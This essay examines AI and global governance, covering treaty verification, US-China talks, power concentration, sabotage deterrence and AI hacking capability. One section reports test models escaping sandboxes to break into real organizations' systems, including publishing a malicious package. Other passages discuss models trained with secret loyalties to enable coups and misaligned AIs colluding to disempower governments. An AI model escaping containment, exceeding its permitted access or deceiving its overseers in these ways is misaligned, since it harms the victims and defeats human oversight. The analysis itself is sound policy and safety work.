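AI development could itself become a Type-2a problem. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes a race in which developers spend less on safety research, refuse to delay for testing, and avoid control methods that would slow their systems. An agreement to slow down could make every competitor safer, but each would worry that the others were cheating.

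Inspectors can count the chips used to train AI models, though not the ideas behind them. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make and which use a great deal of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets out three steps. Inspectors would first locate the chips by securing the supply chain, then rule out sites too small for a large training run, and finally check that the remaining sites were not carrying one out.

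*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how to do the last step from outside the chips. Devices that both sides had vetted would record random samples of the data passing between servers. Analysts would compare the samples with the work the operator had declared, since answering customers' questions should not produce the same traffic as a training run. Separate sensors would measure things such as the chips' power use, to help show that nobody had moved large numbers of them to a secret site. Either layer might still detect cheating if the other were defeated.

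Both methods work best on chips that inspectors know about. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might train a large model together. Companies now build huge data centres because they don't need to hide them, but a ban would give cheats a reason to split training across smaller sites.

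In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, published a draft treaty that shows how tight the limits might have to be. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed in 2022. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to register it and allow monitoring. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 of these chips would take about five years to reach the training limit. A hidden site with 5,000 chips would take about six days, and could repeat GPT-4's training in four months. Inspectors would therefore have to find such a site before it started work.

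The treaty would also ban some AI research, which is harder to check because a researcher may need only a few chips and a good idea. Better methods would gradually let people do more with less computing power, so the treaty's limits would have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues think their plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they accept that later advances could weaken it and that governments lacked the political will to adopt it.

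### Where the talks stand

The United States and China agreed to much less when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. They set up a regular exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the exchange the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders had rejected calls from within the American technology industry to slow development.

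The incident channel addresses a failure of information that could lead one government to mistake an accident with the other's AI for an attack. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents it would cover or what should follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

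After November's Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always be involved in AI's military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved it. Since there is almost no chance that a violation would be detected, the promise will hold only if both armed forces want human control anyway. They may well want it, because generals don't want to lose command of their weapons.

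In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

China's foreign ministry repeated in September that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *Китай рассчитывает поддерживать коммуникацию с США через межправительственный диалог по ИИ* (2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for China and the United States to discuss rules that could apply worldwide, according to People's Daily Online's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The UN General Assembly had created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and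 New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, and both deal only with non-military AI. In September 2025, the American government told the Security Council that it rejected centralized international control of AI.

### Does AI supply the missing will?

Optimists such as Krier argue that better thinking brings better coordination. Whether this holds between states depends on why they fail to cooperate. Suppose two governments can each race to build a dangerous AI system or hold back. Each values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 8, a race between both at 4, and holding back alone at 0. Both prefer mutual restraint, but each should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If AI inspectors raise each government's confidence in the other's restraint from 50 to 90 per cent, both have reason to hold back.

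Now suppose racing alone is worth 15. Each government then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so even perfect information about the rival wouldn't change its choice. Only a penalty for racing, or a change in what the governments want, can produce restraint.

Relations between the United States and China have elements of both cases. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said more diplomatically in November that "our interests will not always coincide." His plans included sharing methods for testing models but no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Each government wants to lead partly because it fears what the other would do with the lead, and trustworthy inspections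 could reduce that fear. The other reason is wealth and power, which both would want even if they trusted each other completely.

The history of nuclear test bans suggests that better verification alone may not bring an agreement into force. In 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to enforce a complete test ban and the Soviet Union would accept only three, so they banned tests everywhere except underground. Monitoring later improved so much that a worldwide network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. Yet the complete ban, which opened for signature in 1996, has still not come into force, because several states that must ratify it have not. Most of those states have nevertheless stopped testing.

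States also have difficulty making believable promises about the future. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war harms both sides, there is usually a settlement that both should prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it because each hides its strength, which AI might help reveal. They may also fail because a country that is growing stronger can't convincingly promise not to demand more later. Rapid progress in AI could make this second problem worse by shifting power between states within months.

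AI could change some interests by making cooperation less burdensome. If it helped scientists develop clean energy that cost less than fossil fuels everywhere, states would have little reason to cheat on emissions, much as substitutes made it easier to give up the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. This seems more promising for Type-2b problems than negotiating with billions of agents. It is harder to imagine a similar substitute for military superiority.

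In treaties on weapons or on AI itself, better detection may not deter cheating if AI also increases the gain from it. AI inspectors that raised the chance of catching a breach from 40 to 80 per cent would protect a treaty if the gain from a successful breach equalled the penalty. They would fail if the same progress in AI raised that gain to nine times the penalty. A government that expected them to fail might prefer to sabotage its rival's projects or try to win the race.

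## Could one power end the condition by dominating the rest?

A government that won such a race decisively would no longer need its rivals' promises. Bostrom writes that, if the vulnerable world hypothesis were the only concern, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to be so dominant that it could impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else "in a sufficiently dire emergency". The superpower would not have to run the world day to day. Bostrom does not say whether this arrangement would be good overall.

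If one power dominated the rest completely, the result would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top that can prevent challenges to itself. The term applies however that power makes decisions or treats people. His examples in *Superintelligence* (2014) include a democracy, a tyranny, a single dominant AI, and a set of global norms with effective enforcement. A world federation with elections and courts would therefore be a singleton if no member could break away and rearm. The United States was far stronger than any other country after the Soviet Union collapsed, but it was not a singleton, because it could not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

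### How AI could put one power ahead

The leading AI companies are only a few months apart. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, argues that the same few months could become a vast gap in ability once AI greatly speeds up AI research. If the amount of work that a company's AI can do doubles every T months, a three-month lead is worth a factor of 2^(3/T):

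| Time for AI's output to double | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

The bottom row requires explosive growth that lasts for months. If the leader runs short of chips or easy ideas before then, its competitors catch up. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hadshar accepts that this growth might stop early or never start. Progress might also come to depend less on expensive training, which would let more companies reach the frontier.

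A lead in AI gives its holder power over other people only if AI can replace the people whose cooperation rulers now need. Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone attempting something on that scale has had to persuade, pay or frighten many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, estimate how many AI workers might replace human ones. They expect the largest AI company to have enough computing power for about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-level workers. Each could work nearly five times as many hours a year as an American does, so together they would do the work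 of 5 million to 50 billion people. The world has about 20 million full-time researchers, so the low estimate is a quarter of that workforce and the high one is 2,500 times as large. The range is this wide because nobody knows how many calculations per second a human brain performs.

Some of those workers could design weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might be able to destroy a rival's infrastructure with a cyberattack but would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear them, perhaps because it had used AI to locate every submarine and mobile launcher, or because it had a working missile defence. As long as several countries have nuclear weapons, a state would probably need a strategic monopoly to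 become a singleton by force.

A country might also outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. It would produce half of world output within five years and 99 per cent within 25. Hadshar thinks this is less likely than the arithmetic suggests, partly because trade would spread some of the growth and other countries would copy the technology. Wealth also wouldn't guarantee dominance. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist, and a poor country with nuclear weapons can resist a rich one.

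### How a few people could seize a state

The dominant power could be a lawful government or a small group that had taken one over. Even dictators rely on people to fight, administer and produce. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that coups depend heavily on expectations, because soldiers try to join whichever side they think the others will join. Unlike soldiers, machines built to obey one person would not need to be won over.

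Leaders could ask for that obedience openly. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a government rushes robot soldiers into service during a crisis. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state but doesn't settle which comes first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. Training them to put the law first might not prevent this, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal, and a robot may have only the leader's account of events.

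If AI did nearly all of an AI company's research, the chief executive could instead order it to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model would help build the same loyalty into its successors, and an army might eventually deploy one without knowing about the loyalty. By 2025 researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues describe this deception as basic and easy to discover. Auditors might be able to detect better deception if they had AI as good as the company's and could inspect the training data.

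Exclusive access to the best AI could be enough to seize power, even without loyal machines. A few officials or executives might use it to plan a takeover or to hack robots that an army had already deployed. They might not need many robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* connects this risk to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, because somebody has to decide which institutions may use it. No army yet relies mainly on robots that a hacker could turn against it, but companies already use some models that they have not released to the public.

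Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. They also want AI companies to audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent institutions. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power.

A coup captures only one state. Hadshar notes that no institution today makes all the important decisions, so a group that seized a government might still be far from controlling the world. It would be closest if it seized the country that led in AI, because it would take over that lead as well.

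### The 23 per cent estimate

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026), the pseudonymous writer nonplus put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that its makers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who gave the first assumption an 80 per cent chance, and the second a 70 per cent chance if the first holds, would put the chance that both hold and fewer than 25 people end up in control at about 13 per cent.

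Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader account for about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. The main reason nonplus gives for this lower figure is that governments can notice when one of their own companies is growing too strong and intervene. A head of government who teams up with the company removes that obstacle.

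We have no record of similar events to check these numbers against. Their ranges are wide, and nonplus combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a guess into parts can expose contradictions, but it doesn't add evidence. The ranking of the routes seems more trustworthy than the total, since heads of government already command armies and company executives don't.

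The 23 per cent figure is also not the probability of a singleton. A federation answerable to billions of voters would be a singleton but would not count towards it. Two dictators who divided the world between them might count, even though they could still go to war with each other.

### Rivals and regulators

The United States and China are the two dominant powers in AI, and officials and analysts describe a future shaped by one country's AI or the other's, according to AFP's *AI looms large ahead of Xi, Trump summit* (2026). Each is therefore an obstacle to the other's dominance. Building the better model would not change this, because a state that had lost the AI race could still destroy its rival's cities.

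Cotra is less confident than nonplus that governments will be able to restrain companies. Police and armies may come to need AI to defend people against AI, and if one company were far ahead, they would have to get it from the company they were supposed to control. The company might instead keep its best model for itself and use it to develop weapons, and the government might not see the danger in time.

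Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would have to check compliance with both rules. One of Cotra's readers thinks governments are more likely to nationalize the companies, at least in part. That would reduce the threat from executives, but it would give control of the companies' systems to the heads of government who account for most of nonplus's estimate.

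American supervision of the companies looked light in autumn 2026. On 29 September their executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Under it, each company's board is responsible for auditing the company, and no government body collects the results or can punish a breach (Görgen, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, 2026). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a new American body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October. It commissioned a report on AI's risks and gave one official the job of setting up incident reporting. The government might therefore be late to notice a company trying to seize power, though none of this means that it would hesitate to stop the attempt.

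### Deterrence by sabotage

States could sabotage a rival's AI project if they feared it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build AI that would let it dominate, the others have a reason to intervene, because a superintelligence under that state's control could threaten their survival, and one that escaped its control could threaten everyone's. They might covertly degrade a training run, disable data centres with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb them. A state that expected this response would have little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position.

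The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because a state can wait until it has been attacked before it retaliates with nuclear weapons. Saboteurs have to act before the rival gains the upper hand, while the threat still looks like an ordinary data centre, so they risk attacking another country's economy on a suspicion. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and give rivals some view of what happens inside. These measures work best while dangerous AI needs enormous data centres, because rivals might never find a project that needed only a few thousand chips.

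If MAIM works, the world stays semi-anarchic. No authority stands above the states, and each avoids forbidden projects because it fears the others. This may be much safer than an unrestrained race, but threats against data centres would not make governments cut emissions or monitor laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with terrorism separately, through controls on chips, model files and dangerous requests, and many of those controls need states to cooperate. MAIM would also stop any one state from ending the condition by dominating the rest, since every serious attempt would invite sabotage.

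Carrying out the threat of sabotage could also start a major war. If states carried out one act of sabotage a year, and each had a 5 per cent chance of starting such a war, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be 64 per cent. At 1 per cent per act, it would be 18 per cent. If deterrence worked perfectly, no state would need to carry out sabotage, but rivals might stop believing the threat of a state that never did.

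### Takeover by AI

A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could end human rule. Cotra imagines that the American and Chinese armed forces both come to depend on such systems. The two sets of AI might then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. A would-be dictator would run the same risk. Davidson and colleagues note that a coup carried out with deceptive AI might succeed only until the AI took power for itself.

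*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* points out that power might end up with a few AI systems or with a great many. A single ruling AI would be a singleton, while many AIs with conflicting goals might be in anarchy among themselves. In either case, people would leave the semi-anarchic default condition without gaining the protection they wanted from leaving it.

### Would dominance be enough?

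A human government that dominated the rest could settle most of the conflicts that treaties leave open. For example, it could disarm all other states or force them to cut emissions.

A state that could dominate the others might not try to. Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten war to force an agreement. American leaders made no such threat, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The United States had only a few dozen bombs as late as 1948, and few Americans wanted another world war. AI might weaken both restraints if it could disarm a rival without killing millions and occupy a country with few soldiers.

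Bostrom's emergency might also be over before the dominant power could do much about it. That power could quickly order every government to monitor its laboratories, but the governments would need years to install the equipment and train the inspectors.

Controlling other governments would not remove the apocalyptic residual. The dominant power would still have to build something like the High-tech Panopticon, with the same blind spots, or make other states build it.

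A dominant power would have an advantage in policing mainly because it could overrule states that refused to take part. But if resentment of its rule doubled the number of people willing to destroy civilization from Bostrom's 8,200, a system that missed one in a thousand of them would miss about 16 people instead of eight.

### The struggle for dominance

An attempt to become dominant could itself create a Type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful states have the means and a reason to devastate civilization. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that merely pursuing a decisive breakthrough might tempt rivals to act while they still can. AI that could locate every submarine would also recreate the conditions of Bostrom's safe first strike.

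Suppose a state believes that falling under a rival's control would do it 100 units of harm, that a preventive war would do it 30, and that the war would have a 60 per cent chance of stopping the rival. War is the less harmful choice on average if the rival would otherwise have more than a 50 per cent chance of achieving dominance. At exactly 50 per cent, the war would prevent an expected 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 units of harm, which equals the harm it would do. Each sign that the rival is pulling ahead therefore makes an attack more likely.

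The result changes if the state expects to be treated well. If living under the rival's control would mean a loss of only 40, war would not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain to win. A leading power could therefore make its rise less dangerous by promising the others security, a share of the wealth and a say in decisions. This would work only if they believed it would keep those promises after they had lost the power to enforce them.

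## Could AI weaken governments before it strengthens them?

Surveillance, treaties and dominance all require governments that can use AI. Companies, criminals and private citizens may be able to use it sooner. AI would then worsen the semi-anarchic default condition at first, because people's ability to do harm would grow faster than the state's ability to stop them.

### Why private users might get ahead

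Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in his *AI and Leviathan* essays that AI would weaken governments first. He imagines that everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could stop caring about privacy or line their homes and underwear with lead, or the state could ban the glasses and inspect everyone's eyewear. Agreeing not to use them wouldn't work, since each person gains from owning a pair whatever the others do. Hammond thinks AI is barely different from the glasses, since it can already work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys.

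He expects private organizations to exploit such abilities first, partly because the law restricts governments more. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the police might still be unable to use it on a suspect who refused, because the American constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves. American law also forbids most employers to require lie-detector tests, but that rule would be hard to enforce if employers could run the test on a secret recording of an employee's face.

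Hammond uses ride-hailing as his model for what happens next. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years, and apps that monitor and rate drivers took over much of a public commission's work. In his scenario for the Foundation for American Innovation, private arbitrators later replace many courts, and neighbourhoods buy their own drones and cameras. By the 2040s, cities that are run as company towns scan vehicles at checkpoints and test their sewage for engineered pathogens.

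The taxi example is weaker than he suggests, because New York's government lost control of the market and then regained much of it. Its Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses Uber's drivers and cars, and in 2018, seven years after Uber arrived, the city froze most new vehicle licences and set minimum pay for drivers.

Private security would also be a poor substitute for the policing Bostrom has in mind. A gated town has good reason to scan incoming vehicles, but little reason to pay to monitor a laboratory a thousand miles away. Testing the town's sewage might warn residents about an engineered virus, but only once the virus was spreading.

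### The narrow corridor

Hammond expects that governments will be tempted to clamp down "in a totalitarian fashion" if they see AI as a threat to their authority. Governments could therefore fail in two ways, by losing authority or by becoming totalitarian. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) analyses both using a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson.

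The balance between state and society can be shown on a graph, with the power of the state on one axis and the power of society on the other. Society means everyone who can organize without the government, such as companies, unions, churches and protesters. If the state is much stronger, it becomes a "despotic Leviathan" (after Hobbes's name for the sovereign) that can suppress everyone else. If society is much stronger, the state is an "absent Leviathan", too weak to keep order or protect people's rights. Liberty survives only in a narrow corridor of the graph, where the two are roughly in balance.

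Countries can move along the corridor as well as fall out of it, because state and society can grow stronger together. In the early twentieth century, industrial work made it easier for many people to organize against their governments, and democracies adapted by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining. AI could upset the balance in either direction, by giving officials a much more detailed view of society or by giving private groups abilities that overwhelm the authorities.

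Decentralization alone doesn't push a country out of the corridor. Hammond points out that Switzerland gives its 26 cantons a great deal of power and is still one of the freest and best-run countries, whereas Afghanistan's weak central state left an opening for the Taliban to supply order.

A country can be inside the corridor with much weaker policing than Bostrom's standard requires. Switzerland is well inside it but cannot make murder "virtually impossible". A country that drifted towards an absent state would move deeper into the semi-anarchic condition. A despotic state might escape the condition at home, but its relations with other despotic states could remain just as anarchic.

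One failure could also lead to the other. Hammond generally favours open-source AI, but he warns that if tools for attack spread faster than defences, open-sourcing everything could create the conditions for the all-powerful state that supporters of open source fear most.

### Hacking as a test case

Hacking is a good place to look for early signs of this, because software spreads quickly and an attacker doesn't need a laboratory. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

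The institute then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. It had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. As the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports, two OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

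| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At $168 each, about 6,000 such attacks would cost a million dollars. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

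The conditions favoured the attacker, though. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In a real company, staff would have had a median of 15 hours to notice the intruder and shut it out. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests for this reason. The result is strong evidence that a lack of human skill among attackers no longer protects a well-built network. It does not show how often the models would beat alert defenders, or whether members of the public could get them to attempt an attack.

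Progress has also been faster than the institute expected. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about threefold a year. Three months later it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, which implies about sixfold growth a year.

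Criminals took longer to use AI than these results might suggest. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers combined hacking tools designed for security testers with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, and they exploited only weaknesses that experts already knew about (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

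This partly supports Hammond. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the centre, expects attacks to keep growing because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital that lets AI change its live systems risks shutting down a ward, while a criminal has much less reason to worry about damaging systems. But defenders have gained a lot too. The developers of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

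### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during testing. They had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, according to Horne (2026) in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. One model got into a live database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment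 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The AI Security Institute also had an incident when it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Models from Google and Meta reached real systems that summer too. In most of the companies' cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

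So neither the leading companies nor a specialist government body could reliably keep these tools inside a test. They could also be slow to notice when they had failed. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, even though it had a transcript of what the model did. A government that relied on the company's reports would not have found out any sooner.

These incidents don't show that the public versions of these models are out of control. Anthropic was running its models without their usual safeguards, and its searches found only four serious cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. That is worrying, but it is different from a criminal gaining control of a model or a model pursuing its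 own plan. The incidents are also weak evidence about mass killing, since breaking into a database falls far short of devastating civilization.

### Can enforcement arrive in time?

In June 2026, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking: "The timeline is not years, it is months". Governments usually need years to build a new system of enforcement.

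Suppose a dangerous ability appears in one company's model and becomes widely available six months later. That delay is consistent with the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, which puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It could shrink to days if someone leaked the model's files or published a simple recipe for reproducing the ability.

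The table assumes that a government starts building an enforcement system on the day the ability appears and completes one stage at a time. The durations are illustrative. In the last column, AI makes both technical work and the spread of the ability ten times faster. It halves the time needed to buy and install equipment but doesn't speed up legislatures or courts.

| Stage | Months at today's pace | Months with faster AI |
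|---|---|---|
| Design and test the system | 20 | 2 |
| Pass a law | 12 | 12 |
| Buy and install equipment | 24 | 12 |
| Settle court challenges | 12 | 12 |
| **Enforcement ready** | **68** | **38** |
| **Ability widely available** | **6** | **0.6** |
| **Time without protection** | **62** | **about 37** |

Faster AI cuts the time without protection by about two years, but it also leaves the government only 18 days, instead of six months, before the dangerous ability spreads. More dangerous abilities also appear while the government is building its first system. If a new one appears every two years at today's pace, about three will appear before the system is ready. If AI progress is ten times faster, about 16 will.

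The government could avoid the gap by starting early. In the faster case, it would have to start about three years before the ability appeared. Those three years would bring as much progress as 30 years at today's pace, so officials would be preparing for an ability that nobody could yet describe.

Society could survive a few years of weak enforcement if AI gave people the ability to hack, but perhaps not if it gave them the ability to make a pathogen that kills billions.

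Lawmaking and courts may not speed up much, because the work itself causes only part of the delay. AI can draft a bill in minutes, but senators still have to agree to it. Hammond's list of American obstacles includes judicial review, the Senate filibuster, procurement rules, trouble hiring skilled staff and protests from public-sector unions. Some delays also protect people. A court that gave defendants only a day to prepare would be faster, but it would make it easier for the state to punish the innocent.

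AI could slow institutions down. Hammond expects a flood of AI-assisted lawsuits to overwhelm the courts. Officials may also fail to act on what an AI system finds. Bullock and colleagues describe a government trial in which a model identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. The tax department was still slow and inconsistent in acting on the results because it had no clear procedure for doing so.

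Governments can move much faster after a shock. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If a government passed its law that quickly and left court challenges until the system was running, the faster case would leave about 15 months without protection, most of it spent making and installing equipment.

### Why governments might keep up

The timeline assumes that the state has to police everyone who might use a dangerous ability. At first, the state may have to deal with only a few companies, because the most capable models run on those companies' computers. Officials can inspect these companies, regulate them or, in an emergency, take them over. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI says it had already increased its own testing of safeguards when it could not rule out that an upcoming Astra model had reached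 the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking.

This is the best reason to doubt Hammond's sequence, but it holds only until open-weight models catch up. The institute cautions that its estimate of the lag may not apply to the latest jumps in ability, so governments might have longer than six months.

States have also adapted to earlier technologies. Hammond cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the American federal government between 1817 and 1905. Railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, so the economists could compare places with and without these links. They found that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to monitor distant officials. AI also makes monitoring easier, so it could lead to larger and more capable governments.

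China adapted to the internet within a few years. After protesters used social media to organize the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, the Chinese government invested more in online surveillance and prevented a similar movement at home. By 2023 it was drafting rules that would require identity checks and security reviews for services like ChatGPT. Hammond notes in his second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that liberal democracies are unlikely to copy such strict controls.

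These cases don't rule out a dangerous period before governments adapt. In Hammond's account, cheap printing helped cause the English Civil War and other upheavals before it helped build strong nation-states. The telegraph is a more reassuring precedent, but it gave private individuals no new means of mass killing.

Some of Hammond's forecasts from 2023 now look too optimistic. He expected the gap between open and closed models to have widened by about 2030, but in hacking it had narrowed by mid-2026. He also expected the largest models to prove "eminently controllable", and the break-ins are evidence against that. The narrower gap and the break-ins both make it harder for governments to keep up.

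Countries would probably adapt at very different speeds. In Hammond's scenario, the world of the 2040s has police states, failed states and high-tech open societies modelled on Estonia. A pathogen made in a failed state could reach the open societies. He imagines strong states using AI to conquer their failed neighbours and restore security. This would close some gaps in policing by putting more people under governments they did not choose.

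## Could AI enforcement make tyranny permanent?

A state able to stop every would-be mass killer could probably also stop anyone trying to overthrow it. Tyrannies so far either have ended or are still fairly young, like North Korea's, which has lasted since 1948. Lasting tyranny means oppressive rule that has removed the usual ways such rule ends.

### How oppressive rule has ended

Insiders are usually more dangerous to a dictator than popular uprisings are. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as officers and ministers removed 205 of them, and uprisings removed only 32. Other dictators replaced many of the leaders who fell, so tyranny often continues after a dictator loses power.

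| How rule ended | Example | How AI could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Protesters drove out Tunisia's president in 2011 | Software identifies the organizers before a crowd forms |
| Coup | Junior officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 1974 | AI monitors officers, and weapons obey only the ruler |
| Elite defection | The defence minister and a senior general abandoned Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986 | AI does the work of officials whose defection would matter |
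| Succession | Spain held free elections within two years of Francisco Franco's death in 1975 | AI keeps carrying out a dead ruler's instructions |
| Economic failure | The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 after years of stagnation | AI workers keep the state solvent |
| Foreign defeat | The Allies destroyed Nazi rule in 1945 | AI gives the regime military dominance over other states |

Closing one of these paths would not make tyranny permanent. Insiders carried out 68 per cent of the removals Svolik counted, so if AI stopped all of those and changed nothing else, leaders would last about three times as long. Even a 1 per cent chance per year of falling by some other path would give a regime a 63 per cent chance of ending within a century.

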